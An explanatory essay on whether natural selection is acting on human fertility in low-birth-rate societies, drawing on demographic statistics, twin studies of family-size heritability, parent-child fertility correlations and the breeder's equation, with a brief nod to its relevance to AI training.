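# Natural selection on human fertility today, and whether populations are re-adapting to low birth rates

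## What selection on fertility means and what would count as re-adaptation

Natural selection occurs when inherited traits become more or less common in a population because the individuals who carry them leave more or fewer descendants. For most of human history, much of it worked through early death. Child mortality in rich countries is now so low that selection there acts mainly through how many children people have over their lifetimes. That number varies a good deal. In some Western European countries a quarter of women remain childless, according to Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding variation in human fertility*, while other women have large families. Part of this variation is inherited, so selection continues even where nearly everyone has access to contraception.

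Humans evolved strong drives for sex, for status and for the care of infants. For a long time these drives had roughly the same effect as a wish for many descendants, because sex led to pregnancy, status brought the means to feed a family, and care kept babies alive. Contraception has since weakened the link between sex and birth, and low child mortality means that parents who want two grown children no longer need to have five or six. Contraception and abortion appear throughout recorded history, and birth control is still far from perfect. Sear and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned. Even so, low fertility is an evolutionary puzzle. Life-history theory, which deals with how organisms divide resources between growth, survival and reproduction, would lead us to expect richer populations to have more children, but populations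 had fewer as they industrialised.

This interests people who study AI training because human evolution is a common example of a process that selected for one thing and produced minds that pursue another. Some of them read it as a warning about AI systems. That warning may need qualifying if selection is now bringing human behaviour back towards reproduction.

### The demographic transition

The demographic transition is the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones that has accompanied economic development over the last two centuries. In the usual account, births and deaths are both frequent at first, and the population stays small. Death rates then fall as sanitation and medicine improve, while birth rates stay high, so the population grows. Later, birth rates also fall, and growth levels off once both rates are low. Sear and colleagues stress that this is a description, not a causal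 theory. To indicate the size of the change, they report averages of 6.1 children per woman in 70 populations without deliberate birth control and 2.6 in 70 populations with it.

Replacement level is the fertility at which a generation just replaces itself, about 2.1 children per woman where child mortality is low. It exceeds two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. Statistical offices compare it with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through a given year's birth rates at every age. In 2025 that rate was 0.80 in South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), and 1.14 in Japan, according to *Baby Decline*, Nippon.com's summary of health ministry statistics. The Office for National Statistics' *Births in England and Wales* (2026) gives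 1.39 for England and Wales. The Wall Street Journal calculated 1.57 for the United States from provisional federal data, in an article on the site of the Greek newspaper To Vima. Israel is the exception among rich countries, with a rate of 2.87 in 2024 against an average of 1.40 across the OECD's mostly rich members, according to the OECD's *Fertility rates*.

The United Nations (2024) put the world fertility rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it has probably already fallen below replacement (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026). According to Aris (2026), *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they set worldwide replacement closer to 2.2 to allow for higher mortality in poor countries. The United Nations' central projection is that world fertility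 will fall below replacement in about two decades.

The total fertility rate is a poor guide to selection because it drops when women postpone births, even if they end up having as many children. Completed fertility, the number of children women have over their lifetimes, is what matters for the next generation. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) distinguish the two measures and find that where completed fertility has fallen to low levels, it has not rebounded. Both rising childlessness and smaller families among parents have contributed to the fall.

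Evolutionary researchers disagree about why people in rich societies have so few children. Sear and colleagues recount three explanations that the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder set out in 1998. First, small families might eventually leave more descendants, if a few well-provided children do better in a competitive economy than many poor ones. Second, culture might have led people to have fewer children, for instance because they copy high-status people who have few. Third, human psychology might be poorly adapted to modern conditions, which biologists call adaptive lag. In Hillard Kaplan's version of this third explanation, parents evolved to keep investing in a child until further investment yields little. That point comes late in an economy that rewards long schooling, so parents stop at one or two children.

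The long-run explanation matters most here because, if it were right, people would already be doing what maximises their descendants and there would be nothing to re-adapt to. Goodman and colleagues tested it with records covering four generations of a Swedish cohort born during the transition. Descendants of smaller families had better schooling and higher incomes, particularly in lines that were already wealthy, but family size made little difference to how many children those descendants had. Sear and colleagues regard the debate as resolved. The Swedish evidence comes from only one country, but it gives some reason to treat the number of children as a fair measure of reproductive success in such societies.

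### Fitness and the conditions for selection

Fitness is a person's or a variant's contribution to the next generation. Researchers who study modern populations usually measure it as relative lifetime reproductive success, which is a person's number of children divided by the average for people born in the same year (Mills and Tropf 2015, *The Biodemography of Fertility*). A woman with three children scores 2.0 if her contemporaries average 1.5, and 0.5 if they average six. Selection depends on these ratios rather than on the average itself, so a population can shrink quickly and undergo strong selection at the same time. A one-child difference between two people produces a difference in relative success four times as large when the average is 1.5 as when it is six.

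Mills and Tropf (2024), in *Genetics and Reproductive Behaviour*, acknowledge that the measure has limits. Some children die young or never have children of their own. Timing also matters, because a family whose members have children at 20 has more generations per century than one whose members wait until 35.

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals differ in some trait, that the trait correlates with fitness, and that offspring inherit part of the difference. If tall people had more children than short people, but differences in height came entirely from childhood diet, the next generation would be no taller as a result.

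Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. The version that matters for selection, h² = V_A / V_P, counts only additive effects, which sum across genes and pass predictably from parent to child. V_A is the additive genetic variance of the trait and V_P is its total variance. Heritability describes differences between people, so a heritability of 0.5 for height does not mean that half of a given person's height comes from genes. It can also change without any change in anyone's DNA. If every child began to eat equally well, environmental differences in height would shrink and heritability would rise.

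### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders combine these quantities in a short formula,

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole parental generation. The response to selection, R, is the change that selection causes in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

In an invented population, a third of adults are 160 cm tall, a third 170 cm and a third 180 cm, and these groups have on average 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 children. The average height is 170 cm. Weighted by number of children, it is (160 × 1.8 + 170 × 2.0 + 180 × 2.2) / 6.0, or about 170.67 cm, so S is 0.67 cm. Other things being equal, the next generation will be about 0.53 cm taller if heritability is 0.8, and about 0.13 cm taller if it is 0.2. These figures assume that height has the same relationship with family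 size in men and women. If the relationship existed in only one sex, the response would be half as large.

Researchers often report the strength of selection as a selection gradient, the slope of relative lifetime reproductive success on the trait, usually per standard deviation. In this example, the standard deviation is about 8.2 cm, and each extra standard deviation of height goes with an increase in children of about 8% of the average, a gradient of 0.08. Multiplying this gradient by the standard deviation gives S.

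The equation can give the wrong answer when something else affects both the trait and fertility, which is a concern for nearly all the human evidence. If wealth made people both taller and more likely to have large families, S would be positive, but the genes for height might not be spreading. The equation also leaves out changes in the environment, and better food can add far more to average height than any plausible selection. Mills and Tropf are cautious about forecasts for this reason among others. Cultural and environmental factors drive much of the selection on people today, and they change fast, but selection produces much genetic change only if it keeps the same direction for many generations. The demographic transition has taken two centuries, or about seven generations of thirty years.

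Twin and family studies can estimate heritability without examining DNA, while genetic studies examine it directly. A genetic variant is one of the alternative forms of DNA at a place in the genome where people differ, usually by a single chemical letter. A person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. Each variant has a tiny effect on traits like height or number of children.

A polygenic score combines many such variants. To calculate it, researchers first run a genome-wide association study, which searches the genome for variants that are more common in people with more of a trait, and use it to estimate how much the trait changes with each copy of a variant. They then multiply the number of copies a person has of each variant by that variant's estimate and add up the results. The score predicts the trait imperfectly, but because it depends only on DNA, researchers can compare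 its average across birth years to see whether the variants that raise it have become more common. If variants that raise height also go with having more children, later generations should be genetically taller, as Mills and Tropf explain, though they may not actually be taller.

### Why fitness should have little heritable variation, and why it may have some

Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930, states that selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. The theorem follows from the breeder's equation, R = h²S. For any trait, S equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. If the trait is relative fitness itself, that covariance is its variance, so S = V_P and R = h²V_P = V_A.

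Selection uses up the variation it acts on. A variant that reliably raises the number of surviving children spreads until everyone has it, and one that lowers the number disappears. After long enough in a steady environment, the remaining differences in fitness should come mostly from luck, circumstances and new mutations, so the heritability of fitness should be close to zero. According to Mills and Tropf, this expectation is one reason researchers historically neglected the genetics of fertility. However, the theorem predicts zero heritability only if we also assume that the population is at equilibrium, which is unlikely just after a demographic transition.

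A new environment can turn existing differences between people into differences in fitness. For example, a genetic variant might make its carriers slightly keener to have a baby. Where birth control is unreliable and nearly everyone marries, carriers and non-carriers have families of similar size, so selection does not change how common the variant is. With reliable contraception, carriers will have more children than non-carriers. The variant then contributes to V_A for fitness, and selection can act on it. The same could happen with variants that affect how carefully people use contraception or the age at which they settle down.

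In a related argument from 1996, the demographer J. Richard Udry argued that biological predispositions have little effect where social norms determine when people marry and how many children they have. As people become freer to choose, genetic differences should account for more of the variation in what they do. Because this hypothesis is about the genetic share of variation, it could be wrong if freer choice also gave people more environmental reasons to have few or many children. Comparing heritability estimates across birth cohorts can test it.

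### Three kinds of change that can pass for re-adaptation

In the strict biological sense, re-adaptation is inherited change, caused by selection, that raises reproduction in the new environment. Discussions of whether humanity is "evolving out of" low fertility often fail to distinguish three changes that can each happen without the others: a change in gene frequencies, growth in the share of high-fertility families, and a rise in average fertility.

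Gene frequencies can shift while average fertility falls. Genetic variants associated with larger families may become slightly more common each generation while later marriage, longer schooling or more expensive housing lowers fertility by much more than these variants raise it. Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change caused by selection, and a worsening environment can more than offset that part. The shift does not require a large high-fertility community. It can come from small differences between ordinary families throughout the population.

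High-fertility families can also become a larger share of the population without any genetic cause. Children learn religion and expectations about family size from their parents, and a group that has many children and keeps most of them as members will grow regardless of its genes. Genetic data may be misleading in this case, because variants that are common in the group spread as it grows, including those unrelated to fertility. Gene frequencies in the country then change even though no gene is causing people to have more children.

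A growing share of high-fertility people also does not guarantee a higher average. Suppose a tenth of a population belongs to a community that averages six children per woman, while everyone else averages two. The overall average is 2.4, and if nobody leaves the community or marries out, it makes up a quarter of the next generation. If its fertility then drops to four and everyone else's to 1.5, the overall average falls to about 2.1, even though the community's share of the population has more than doubled.

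Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, the Haredim, are growing as a share of the country's population even as their fertility falls. They are forecast to reach 20–22% by 2065, according to All Israel News' *Despite world-leading fertility, Israel's demographic forecast shifts as ultra-Orthodox birthrates decline*. Births per Haredi woman up to the age of 34 have fallen from 5.9 to 5.1, according to Globes' *Israel's population growth hits historical low*, and the Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, expects completed Haredi fertility to drop to 4.3 by the end of the 2030s. More generally, earlier models had suggested that if high-fertility parents tend to have high-fertility children, the population must eventually grow. *Heritable fertility is not sufficient for positive long term population growth*, by Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, shows formally that this resemblance between parents and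 children does not guarantee growth.

Average fertility can rise without any selection. South Korea's rate rose from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.80 in 2025, far too fast for genetic change. KIHASA, a South Korean research institute, cites work attributing the earlier increase in 2024 to more women being in their early thirties and perhaps to marriages and births postponed during the pandemic. Fertility also recovered in much of Europe in the 2000s, largely because the shift toward later births slowed. Such recoveries often do not last. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports that of 55 countries and territories where fertility was below 1.5 by 2006, 40 later saw it rise by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those it has since dropped back below 1.5.

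Birth statistics alone can neither establish re-adaptation nor rule it out. Researchers need to compare a population's fertility with what it would have been in the same environment if its gene frequencies had not changed. They can't observe that alternative directly, so they have to infer it from evidence that differences in family size are partly genetic, that the variants involved cause people to have more children, and that those variants are becoming more common over generations.

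## Twin studies of family size and the wish for children

Most of the early evidence that differences in family size are partly genetic comes from studies of twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in how many children they have than fraternal twins are, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

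### How the comparison works

The standard model divides the variation in a trait into three proportions that add up to 1. A is the additive genetic part, which is the heritability defined earlier. C is the shared environment, meaning anything other than genes that makes twins raised together alike, such as their parents' religion or income. E is everything else that makes them differ, including their partners, their health, luck and mistakes in the data.

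Identical twins share all of A and all of C, while fraternal twins share half of A and all of C. The correlations between twins should therefore be

r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = ½A + C.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves ½A, so heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations.

Suppose the correlation in number of children is 0.40 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30. The shared environment accounts for the rest of the identical twins' resemblance, 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, and the remaining 0.60 of the variation comes from influences particular to each twin. If the fraternal correlation had also been 0.40, heritability would have been zero, and the shared environment would have explained all the resemblance.

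### The Danish twins

Denmark has a register of nearly every twin pair born there since 1870, and its population registers record who had which children. These records have made Denmark the main source of twin evidence on fertility. Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues studied twins born from 1953 to 1959 in *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility* (2001). According to Mills and Tropf, the correlation in number of children was about 0.30 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal twins, in both sexes. The formula gives a heritability of 0.34 and a shared environment of −0.04. A share of variation can't be negative, so researchers usually then set the shared environment to zero and refit the model. That gave a heritability of about 0.30.

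Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, used a larger sample of 2,729 same-sex pairs born before 1963, all at least 35 years old when the records ended. In women, the correlation in family size was 0.38 for identical twins and 0.16 for fraternal twins, and the heritability was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.42). In men, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.17, and the heritability was 0.25 (0.04 to 0.36), so these data alone do not rule out a very small genetic influence in men. The shared environment accounted for 2% of the variation in women and 5% in men.

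Most of the variation in these studies is individual. Even identical twins often have different numbers of children, and partners are probably an important reason. About 55% of all pairs in the British TwinsUK sample differed, according to *Diverging destinies*.

### Heritability in different periods

Earlier Danish cohorts gave very different results. Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, compared twins born between 1870 and 1910 with twins born between 1953 and 1964. Genetic influences accounted for about 30–50% of the variation in fertility among women born between 1880 and 1890 and those born after 1955, but much less among women born before 1880 or between these two periods. Kohler and Rodgers describe heritability in the earlier cohorts as rising from essentially 0 to 0.40 and then falling back. Men generally showed smaller genetic and larger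 shared-environment effects than women, and their heritability changed less over time.

The women born in the 1880s had their children when Danish couples were starting to limit births within marriage. Those born after 1955 grew up with the pill and with looser expectations about marriage, a change demographers call the second demographic transition. Both peaks fit Udry's prediction that genetic differences matter more when people are freer to choose. They also suggest that the genes involved affect behaviour more than the capacity to conceive, since that capacity would also have mattered before couples limited births.

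Udry's argument does not explain why heritability should fall again after the first transition, when people could still limit births. Briley, Harden and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genotype × Cohort Interaction on Completed Fertility and Age at First Birth*, propose that some people adopt a new practice, such as having a small family, earlier than others partly because of inherited differences in personality and values. During the change, early and late adopters have families of different sizes. Once nearly everyone has adopted the practice, that difference shrinks, and so does the genetic variation in family size.

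Briley and colleagues tested this with 933 American twin pairs. Genetic influences on number of children were trivial for people born from 1920 to 1935 and substantial for those born from 1936 to 1955. They persisted for those born from 1956 to 1970, although genetic influences on age at first birth did not. The increase was in the amount of genetic variation, which the researchers measured directly, and not only in its share of total variation. That share could have risen even if the amount had stayed the same, because total variation in family size fell over the period. However, the sample spans fifty birth years, so it has few pairs for any one period, and the fall in genetic influence that their theory predicts had not appeared for number of children among people born by 1970.

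Evidence from the Netherlands also supports a link with choice. In a study of 100,000 sibling pairs born in the province of Zeeland between 1810 and 1870, which Mills and Tropf describe, heritability rose during the first transition, most of all for women in more urban or religiously liberal areas. In Denmark, Kohler and Rodgers found a similar pattern with schooling among 2,395 pairs of female twins born between 1953 and 1970. Each extra year of primary and secondary school raised the correlation between identical twins by about 0.05 and left the correlation between fraternal twins nearly unchanged. The correlation between identical twins also rose with birth year, but the youngest women were only about 28 when the records ended, so for them the study measured early childbearing as much as final family size.

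Other results fit less well. Among Swedish twins born between 1915 and 1929, who overlap in age with the American group in which genetic influence was trivial, heritability was 0.24 in both sexes. The heritability of birth timing varies even more. Among British women, the heritability of age at first birth was around 0.40 for those who began having children in the 1950s and 1960s, but low for those who began around the end of the Second World War or during the economic troubles of the 1970s and 1980s. British women had reliable contraception in the 1980s, so freedom to choose cannot be the whole explanation. Behrman, Petersen and colleagues found that age at first birth among middle-aged Danish twins differed between families but not systematically between sisters from the same family, which suggests that genes had little influence.

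Wider choice does not always raise heritability. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* pooled data on 193,518 twins from 16 countries. The heritability of schooling was 0.44 for people born in the first half of the twentieth century and 0.38 for those born later, although access to education had widened greatly.

The heritability of family size appears to have varied a good deal, and to have been moderate in several populations with deliberate birth control. The reasons it rose and fell are less certain. The main estimates come from people born before 1970. Women born in 1985 are only now reaching the end of their reproductive years, so twin studies cannot yet measure the heritability of completed family size among people who have lived their whole adult lives under very low fertility.

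### The wish for children

Someone can have a large family without having wanted one. Genes might influence family size through fecundity (the biological capacity to have children), attractiveness to partners, carelessness with contraception or a stronger wish for children. Selection would affect human motivation differently in each case, so researchers have also studied people's wishes and expectations about having children.

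In the psychologist Warren Miller's account of how people come to have children, lasting traits, such as finding babies appealing or dreading the work they bring, shape how many children people want. These desires shape their intentions, which in turn shape their behaviour. According to Mills and Tropf, Miller and his colleagues found that both positive and negative motivations for having children were significantly heritable.

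In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Fertility Expectations and Outcomes*, Rodgers and Doughty (2000) examined relatives in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, an American survey that has followed people who were teenagers or young adults in 1979. The number of children people wanted and the number they expected were both partly heritable, and the shared environment contributed virtually nothing to either. Expectations were more heritable than the number of children people had actually had. This is plausible, since having a child also depends on a partner and on luck. However, many of the participants were still young enough to have more children.

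The result for women was the reverse once their families were complete. In *Linking Fertility Expectations to Fertility Outcomes Biometrically*, Rodgers, Hunter and Kohler compared the family size people expected at about 21 with the number of children they had by the ages of 47 to 55. Among women, heritability was 0.05 for the expected number and 0.38 for the actual number. Among men, it was 0.18 and 0.15. A woman's guess at 21 may be a poor measure of how much she wants children, because she does not yet know about her career, her partner and perhaps her own feelings about babies.

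The Danish data include the age at which people first tried to have a child, a measure closer to an actual decision. Its heritability was 0.52 in women and 0.35 in men, higher than for number of children in the same cohorts. Kohler and colleagues take this as support for their view that genes influence fertility mainly through motivation. The measure relies on people's memories, though, and people who want a child early don't necessarily want many.

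Researchers correlate one twin's wish for children with the other twin's number of children to find out whether the same genes affect both. If the correlation is higher in identical than in fraternal pairs, some genetic influences must be shared. Among the Danish twins, about 10% of the genetic variation in number of children was related to genetic variation in the age at which people first tried to have a child. In the American survey, Rodgers and colleagues put the genetic overlap between expected and actual family size at 25% for men and 92% for women.

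The figure of 92% is weak evidence that women's family size reflects an inherited wish for children. Women's expectations were so weakly heritable that hardly any genetic variation in them could overlap with that in family size. The survey also included only dozens of twin pairs. Its correlation in number of children between identical twin sisters was 0.89, against 0.38 in the much larger Danish sample, and its correlation between half-sisters was negative. These correlations are hard to reconcile with any simple genetic model and are probably due in large part to chance.

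A separate analysis of the same survey by Miller and colleagues, summarised by Mills and Tropf, gives better support for a link. It found that genetic effects on how many children people wanted also influenced the timing of their next child and their final family size. It found no genetic variation in when people intended to have a child. *Genetic Influence Helps Explain Variation in Human Fertility*, a review of the earlier research, similarly concluded that at least part of the genetic influence comes from behaviour that people control.

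That leaves much of the genetic variation unexplained. Another American analysis, by Rodgers, Bard and Miller, found one set of genetic influences on births before age 20 and a separate set on births after it. Many teenage births are unplanned. Genes that make early, unintended pregnancy more likely would count towards the heritability of family size even if they had nothing to do with wanting children.

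### Where twin estimates can go wrong

Twins may differ from other people, and because they always have at least one sibling, twin data leave out families with an only child. In *The Fertility Pattern of Twins and the General Population Compared*, Kohler, Knudsen and colleagues (2002) checked Danish twins born between 1945 and 1964 against the whole population. Female twins started having children slightly later than women in general. Among women born from 1955 to 1959, 33.6% of twins were childless at 30, compared with 27% of all women, but the gap narrowed at later ages. Identical and fraternal twins hardly differed in fertility.

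A related worry is that the tendency to have fraternal twins is partly inherited, so fraternal twins might carry genes for high fertility. This now seems less likely. *Mothers with higher twinning propensity had lower fertility in pre-industrial Europe* examined more than 20,000 mothers. Women with twins had more children overall, but this was because each additional birth gave them another chance of having twins. After adjustment for this, mothers with a greater tendency to have twins had lower fertility.

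The twin method also assumes that the environments of identical twins are no more alike, in ways that affect the trait, than those of fraternal twins. People may treat identical twins alike because they look alike, so researchers have tested this assumption with twins whose families were mistaken about which kind they were. The twins' resemblance usually matched their true genetic relationship rather than what their families believed. Most of this work concerned other traits, but Kohler and Rodgers add that studies of cousins, half-siblings and full siblings give similar conclusions about fertility.

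Twins can also influence each other directly. A woman whose identical twin has just had a baby may decide to have one herself. If identical twins are closer to each other than fraternal twins are, the standard formula will count this influence as genetic. *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026) examined such influence in the earnings of 44,500 American twin pairs. The part of earnings that depends on how well the employer pays had an apparent heritability of 0.21. Same-sex twins were about twice as likely as other same-sex siblings to work for the same firm, and leaving out pairs who did so reduced the estimate to 0.07. This may also have removed some genuine genetic resemblance, but the size of the drop is a reason for caution about twin estimates.

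Partners also complicate the estimates, because a couple's family size depends on both people's wishes and fecundity. In the twin model, differences between the twins' partners count as individual environment, which lowers the heritability of number of children compared with that of the wish for them. This does not in itself invalidate a prediction about evolution, since selection acts on the children people actually have, including those they have because of a partner. However, people may choose partners who want similar numbers of children. Their children then inherit similar tendencies from both parents, which increases the genetic variation available to selection. This inheritance also makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the model assumes, so the standard formula underestimates heritability.

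### From heritability to evolutionary change

If heritability is 0.35, a rough calculation suggests that selection would raise women's average family size by 13% in one generation. Danish women born in 1955 and 1956 had 1.68 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.01, so the variance of their relative lifetime reproductive success was (1.01 / 1.68)², or about 0.36. Under Fisher's theorem, the response to selection equals heritability times this variance, or about 0.13, which would raise the average from 1.68 to about 1.9 children. The corresponding calculation for men gives an increase of about 12%.

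This would be very fast evolution, and it depends on the doubtful assumptions that the same variants raise family size in both sexes, that the environment stays constant, and that all of the measured genetic influence is additive.

The last assumption looks doubtful in the Danish data. If genetic effects are additive, the correlation for identical twins should be at most twice that for fraternal twins, but among Danish women the correlations were 0.38 for identical twins and 0.16 for fraternal twins. This pattern can arise from dominance, where a variant's effect depends on the person's other copy of the same gene, or from epistasis, where it depends on variants elsewhere in the genome. Kohler and Christensen (2000), in *Genetic influences on fertility behavior*, also saw signs of dominance in Danish men.

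Identical twins share whole combinations of variants. A parent passes on only one copy of each gene, so the combinations break up and their effects largely disappear in the next generation. Fraternal twins share on average half of the additive variation and a quarter of the variation due to dominance. If dominance replaces the shared environment in the twin model, the additive part is four times the fraternal correlation minus the identical one. For the Danish women, that is 4 × 0.16 − 0.38 = 0.26, and the response falls from 13% to about 9%. For the sample of women born between 1953 and 1970, Kohler and Rodgers estimated the correlations in an underlying tendency to have children at 0.486 for identical twins and 0.164 for fraternal twins, so the additive part is only 0.17. These estimates of the additive part are imprecise because any error in the fraternal correlation is multiplied by four.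 Influence between identical twins could produce the same pattern, and the heritable part would then also be smaller than the standard estimate.

Changes between periods are a more serious problem for long-range predictions. Briley and colleagues point out that projections of human evolution over many generations assume that the heritability of fertility and its genetic links with other traits are stable. Neither seems to be. A change in heritability will change the speed of selection but not necessarily its direction. If different genes matter in different periods, however, the effects of selection may not accumulate at all. Fertility was similarly heritable among women born in the 1880s and those born after 1955, but women in the earlier group may have differed from one another in how readily they took up birth control within marriage, and women in the later group in whether they wanted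 children at all. Twin correlations within each generation cannot show whether the same genetic variants were responsible in both.

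## How closely children's family size follows their parents'

People from large families tend to have more children than people from small ones. Comparing parents with their children measures this tendency directly and needs no assumptions about twins. Researchers usually ask people how many siblings they have, which gives the size of their parents' family, and correlate that size with the number of children they have had. A correlation of 1 would mean that the parents' family size predicts the children's perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

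### What the correlation measures

If family sizes vary about equally in both generations, the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes is also the fraction of the parents' difference from the average that carries over to their children. In *The Impact of Intergenerationally-Transmitted Fertility and Nuptuality on Population Dynamics*, Murphy and Wang give an example in which families average 2.5 children and the correlation is 0.2. Someone whose parents had five children can expect to have 2.5 + 0.2 × (5 − 2.5) = 3 children, so most of the parents' difference from the average disappears in one generation.

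The correlation can arise in several ways. Parents pass on genes, but also a religion, an idea of how big a family should be, and often their level of education and social class. Growing up with many siblings may itself change how many children people want. Mixing different groups can also produce a correlation, even where individual families have no influence. If farmers averaged five children in both generations and clerks averaged two, a survey covering both would show a correlation even if, within each group, people's family size was unrelated to their parents'. The statistician Karl Pearson, who published the first estimates with two colleagues in 1899, called such correlations "spurious".

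Researchers disagree about which of these causes matters most. Deseret News' *big families are happy families* (2025) describes inherited social status as arguably the explanation with the best evidence, though the economist Tom Vogl told the newspaper that such factors do not explain the whole link in the United States. The Danish twin studies suggest a smaller role for upbringing and class, because the environment siblings share, which includes both, accounted for only 2–5% of the variation in family size. However, those studies also found signs of non-additive genetic effects, which can make twin studies underestimate the influence of the shared environment.

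A low correlation can also conceal strong inheritance, because the number of children someone has depends partly on luck. Suppose daughters inherit a propensity to have children from their mothers. If β is the correlation between a woman's propensity and her actual number of children, and δ is the correlation between mothers' and daughters' propensities, then the correlation between their family sizes is

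r = δβ².

Luck affects the family sizes of both mothers and daughters, so the correlation between them is reduced by a factor of β for each generation. In Murphy and Wang's simulations of England and Wales, β was about 0.5, so the correlation would be only about 0.25 even if every daughter had exactly her mother's propensity. This result depends heavily on how much propensity varies among women, which is hard to measure.

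This model also predicts a correlation between grandparents' and grandchildren's family sizes. The propensity is passed down twice, but chance affects only the two family sizes being compared, so the correlation is δ²β². If δ and β are both 0.5, it is about 0.125 with mothers and 0.06 with grandmothers. If daughters simply responded to the number of children their mothers actually had, the correlation with grandmothers would be 0.125², or less than 0.02. Murphy (2013) reports in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* that studies in the United States and Sweden have found that grandparents' family size predicts that of their grandchildren even after allowing for the parents'. This fits an inherited propensity, but a religion that lasts for generations in a family would have the same effect.

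### Estimates since 1899

In British upper-class families, Pearson and his colleagues found that the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes was 0.04 among 4,418 pairs chosen with few restrictions, and 0.21 among 1,000 pairs from titled families in which both women's marriages had lasted at least 15 years. This difference makes sense because a marriage cut short by death limits family size whatever the couple's inherited tendencies. The correlations also varied over time. When two later researchers divided essentially the same records on fathers and sons by generation, they found correlations of 0.17, 0.04 and 0.02.

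In other populations that did not limit births, children's family size was generally only weakly linked to their parents'. Murphy cites a correlation of 0.02 among 10,931 English mothers and daughters from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, and 0.015 in a French village. Both original studies concluded that family size was not passed on. Murphy and Wang think this goes too far. The English correlation was 0.033 in a better-documented subsample. If β was only 0.3, the correlation in underlying propensity would have been 0.033 / 0.3², or about 0.37, but with a β of 0.6 it would have been 0.09.

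The Hutterites, a communal religious group in North America, are an exception. Although they traditionally did not use birth control, the correlation in family size was 0.31 between parents and sons and 0.23 between parents and daughters. Hutterites live so similarly to one another that differences in class or religion are unlikely to explain these correlations.

Correlations generally rose as birth rates fell. In Utah, the correlation between the family sizes of women born between 1840 and 1899 and those of their mothers was 0.085. In Britain, it was 0.19 for daughters who had their children around the 1920s and 1930s. Murphy compared surveys of 46 populations in 28 mostly developed countries, using people aged 40 and over, most of whom had finished having children. The median correlation across countries was 0.14. The correlation averaged 0.19 in eastern Europe, 0.11 in northern Europe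 and 0.09 in North America. Only Chile's was negative, and it was close to zero. A more recent analysis of Swedish registers, *How Does Birth Order and Number of Siblings Affect Fertility?*, found a correlation of 0.10.

Genes alone could produce correlations as high as these. If heritability were 0.35, as in the Danish women, and all of it were additive, we would expect a correlation of about 0.17 between mothers and daughters even if fathers' genes had no effect on family size. Upbringing could produce a correlation of the same size, however, so these figures do not show that genes are responsible. A lower correlation would still be compatible with substantial heritability within each generation, because different genetic variants may have affected family size in parents and in their children.

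In Murphy's data, people had about 4% more children for each additional sibling they had. Adjusting for people's education, and for religious attendance where the surveys recorded it, reduced this to about 3%. The link was equally strong for men and women, which Murphy takes as a sign that inherited health problems play little part. He thinks any genetic influence in modern populations is more likely to work through behaviour.

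Even a weak link gives people from large families a disproportionate share of the next generation's children. In the largest set of surveys, of 78,118 people, only children had 1.50 children on average, while people with five or more siblings had 2.23. People with at least four siblings made up 27% of those surveyed but had 31% of the children. The relationship is not always linear. Murphy and Knudsen (2002), in *The intergenerational transmission of fertility in contemporary Denmark*, found no difference in fertility between Danes with no siblings and Danes with one, but fertility rose with each additional sibling. They could follow people only until their mid-twenties, so their results concern early childbearing.

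### Whether the link is weakening

Murphy found that the link had stopped strengthening in the most recent generations but had not weakened. An earlier Swedish study also found it stable between people born in 1940 and in 1955. Beaujouan and Solaz (2019), in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, found that it had weakened in France. They used data on 136,735 women born between 1922 and 1966, all at least 45 years old, from a survey attached to the 2011 census. Adjusted for education, occupation, country of birth and parents' background, the link was roughly half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s. Among men it fell later, and by about a third.

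Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the link. The simple correlation for French women was almost the same for those born in 1922–1926 (0.147) and in 1962–1966 (0.153), although it peaked at 0.191 for those born during and just after the Second World War. A correlation depends both on how many more children people have on average for each additional sibling and on how widely family sizes vary. French families increasingly had two children, so the difference in number of children between people from large and small families could shrink while the correlation stayed much the same.

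Among women born in 1927–1931, each additional sibling was associated with 15% higher odds of having more than any given number of children, or 14% after adjustment for education and social background. For women born in 1962–1966, the figures were 10% and 6.5%. The unadjusted link therefore weakened by about a third, and more of it was related to education and social background in the later cohort.

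The unadjusted figures are more relevant to selection. A woman who has a large family partly because she left school early, as her mother did, still contributes more children to the next generation. Years of schooling are partly heritable, so adjusting for education may also remove some genetic influence. The adjusted figures are more useful for asking whether parents directly influence how many children people want.

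Beaujouan and Solaz suggest that this influence has declined because people now have children later, when they are more independent of their parents, and because fewer families are strongly religious. They had no data to test the explanation about religion. They point out that some of the other studies covered fewer generations, had smaller samples or included people who had not finished having children. France may have changed earlier than other countries. According to Murphy, in *Tidligt forældreskab i dagens Danmark*, the link remained positive in both sexes among about a million Danes born between 1960 and 1975, but many of them were still of childbearing age.

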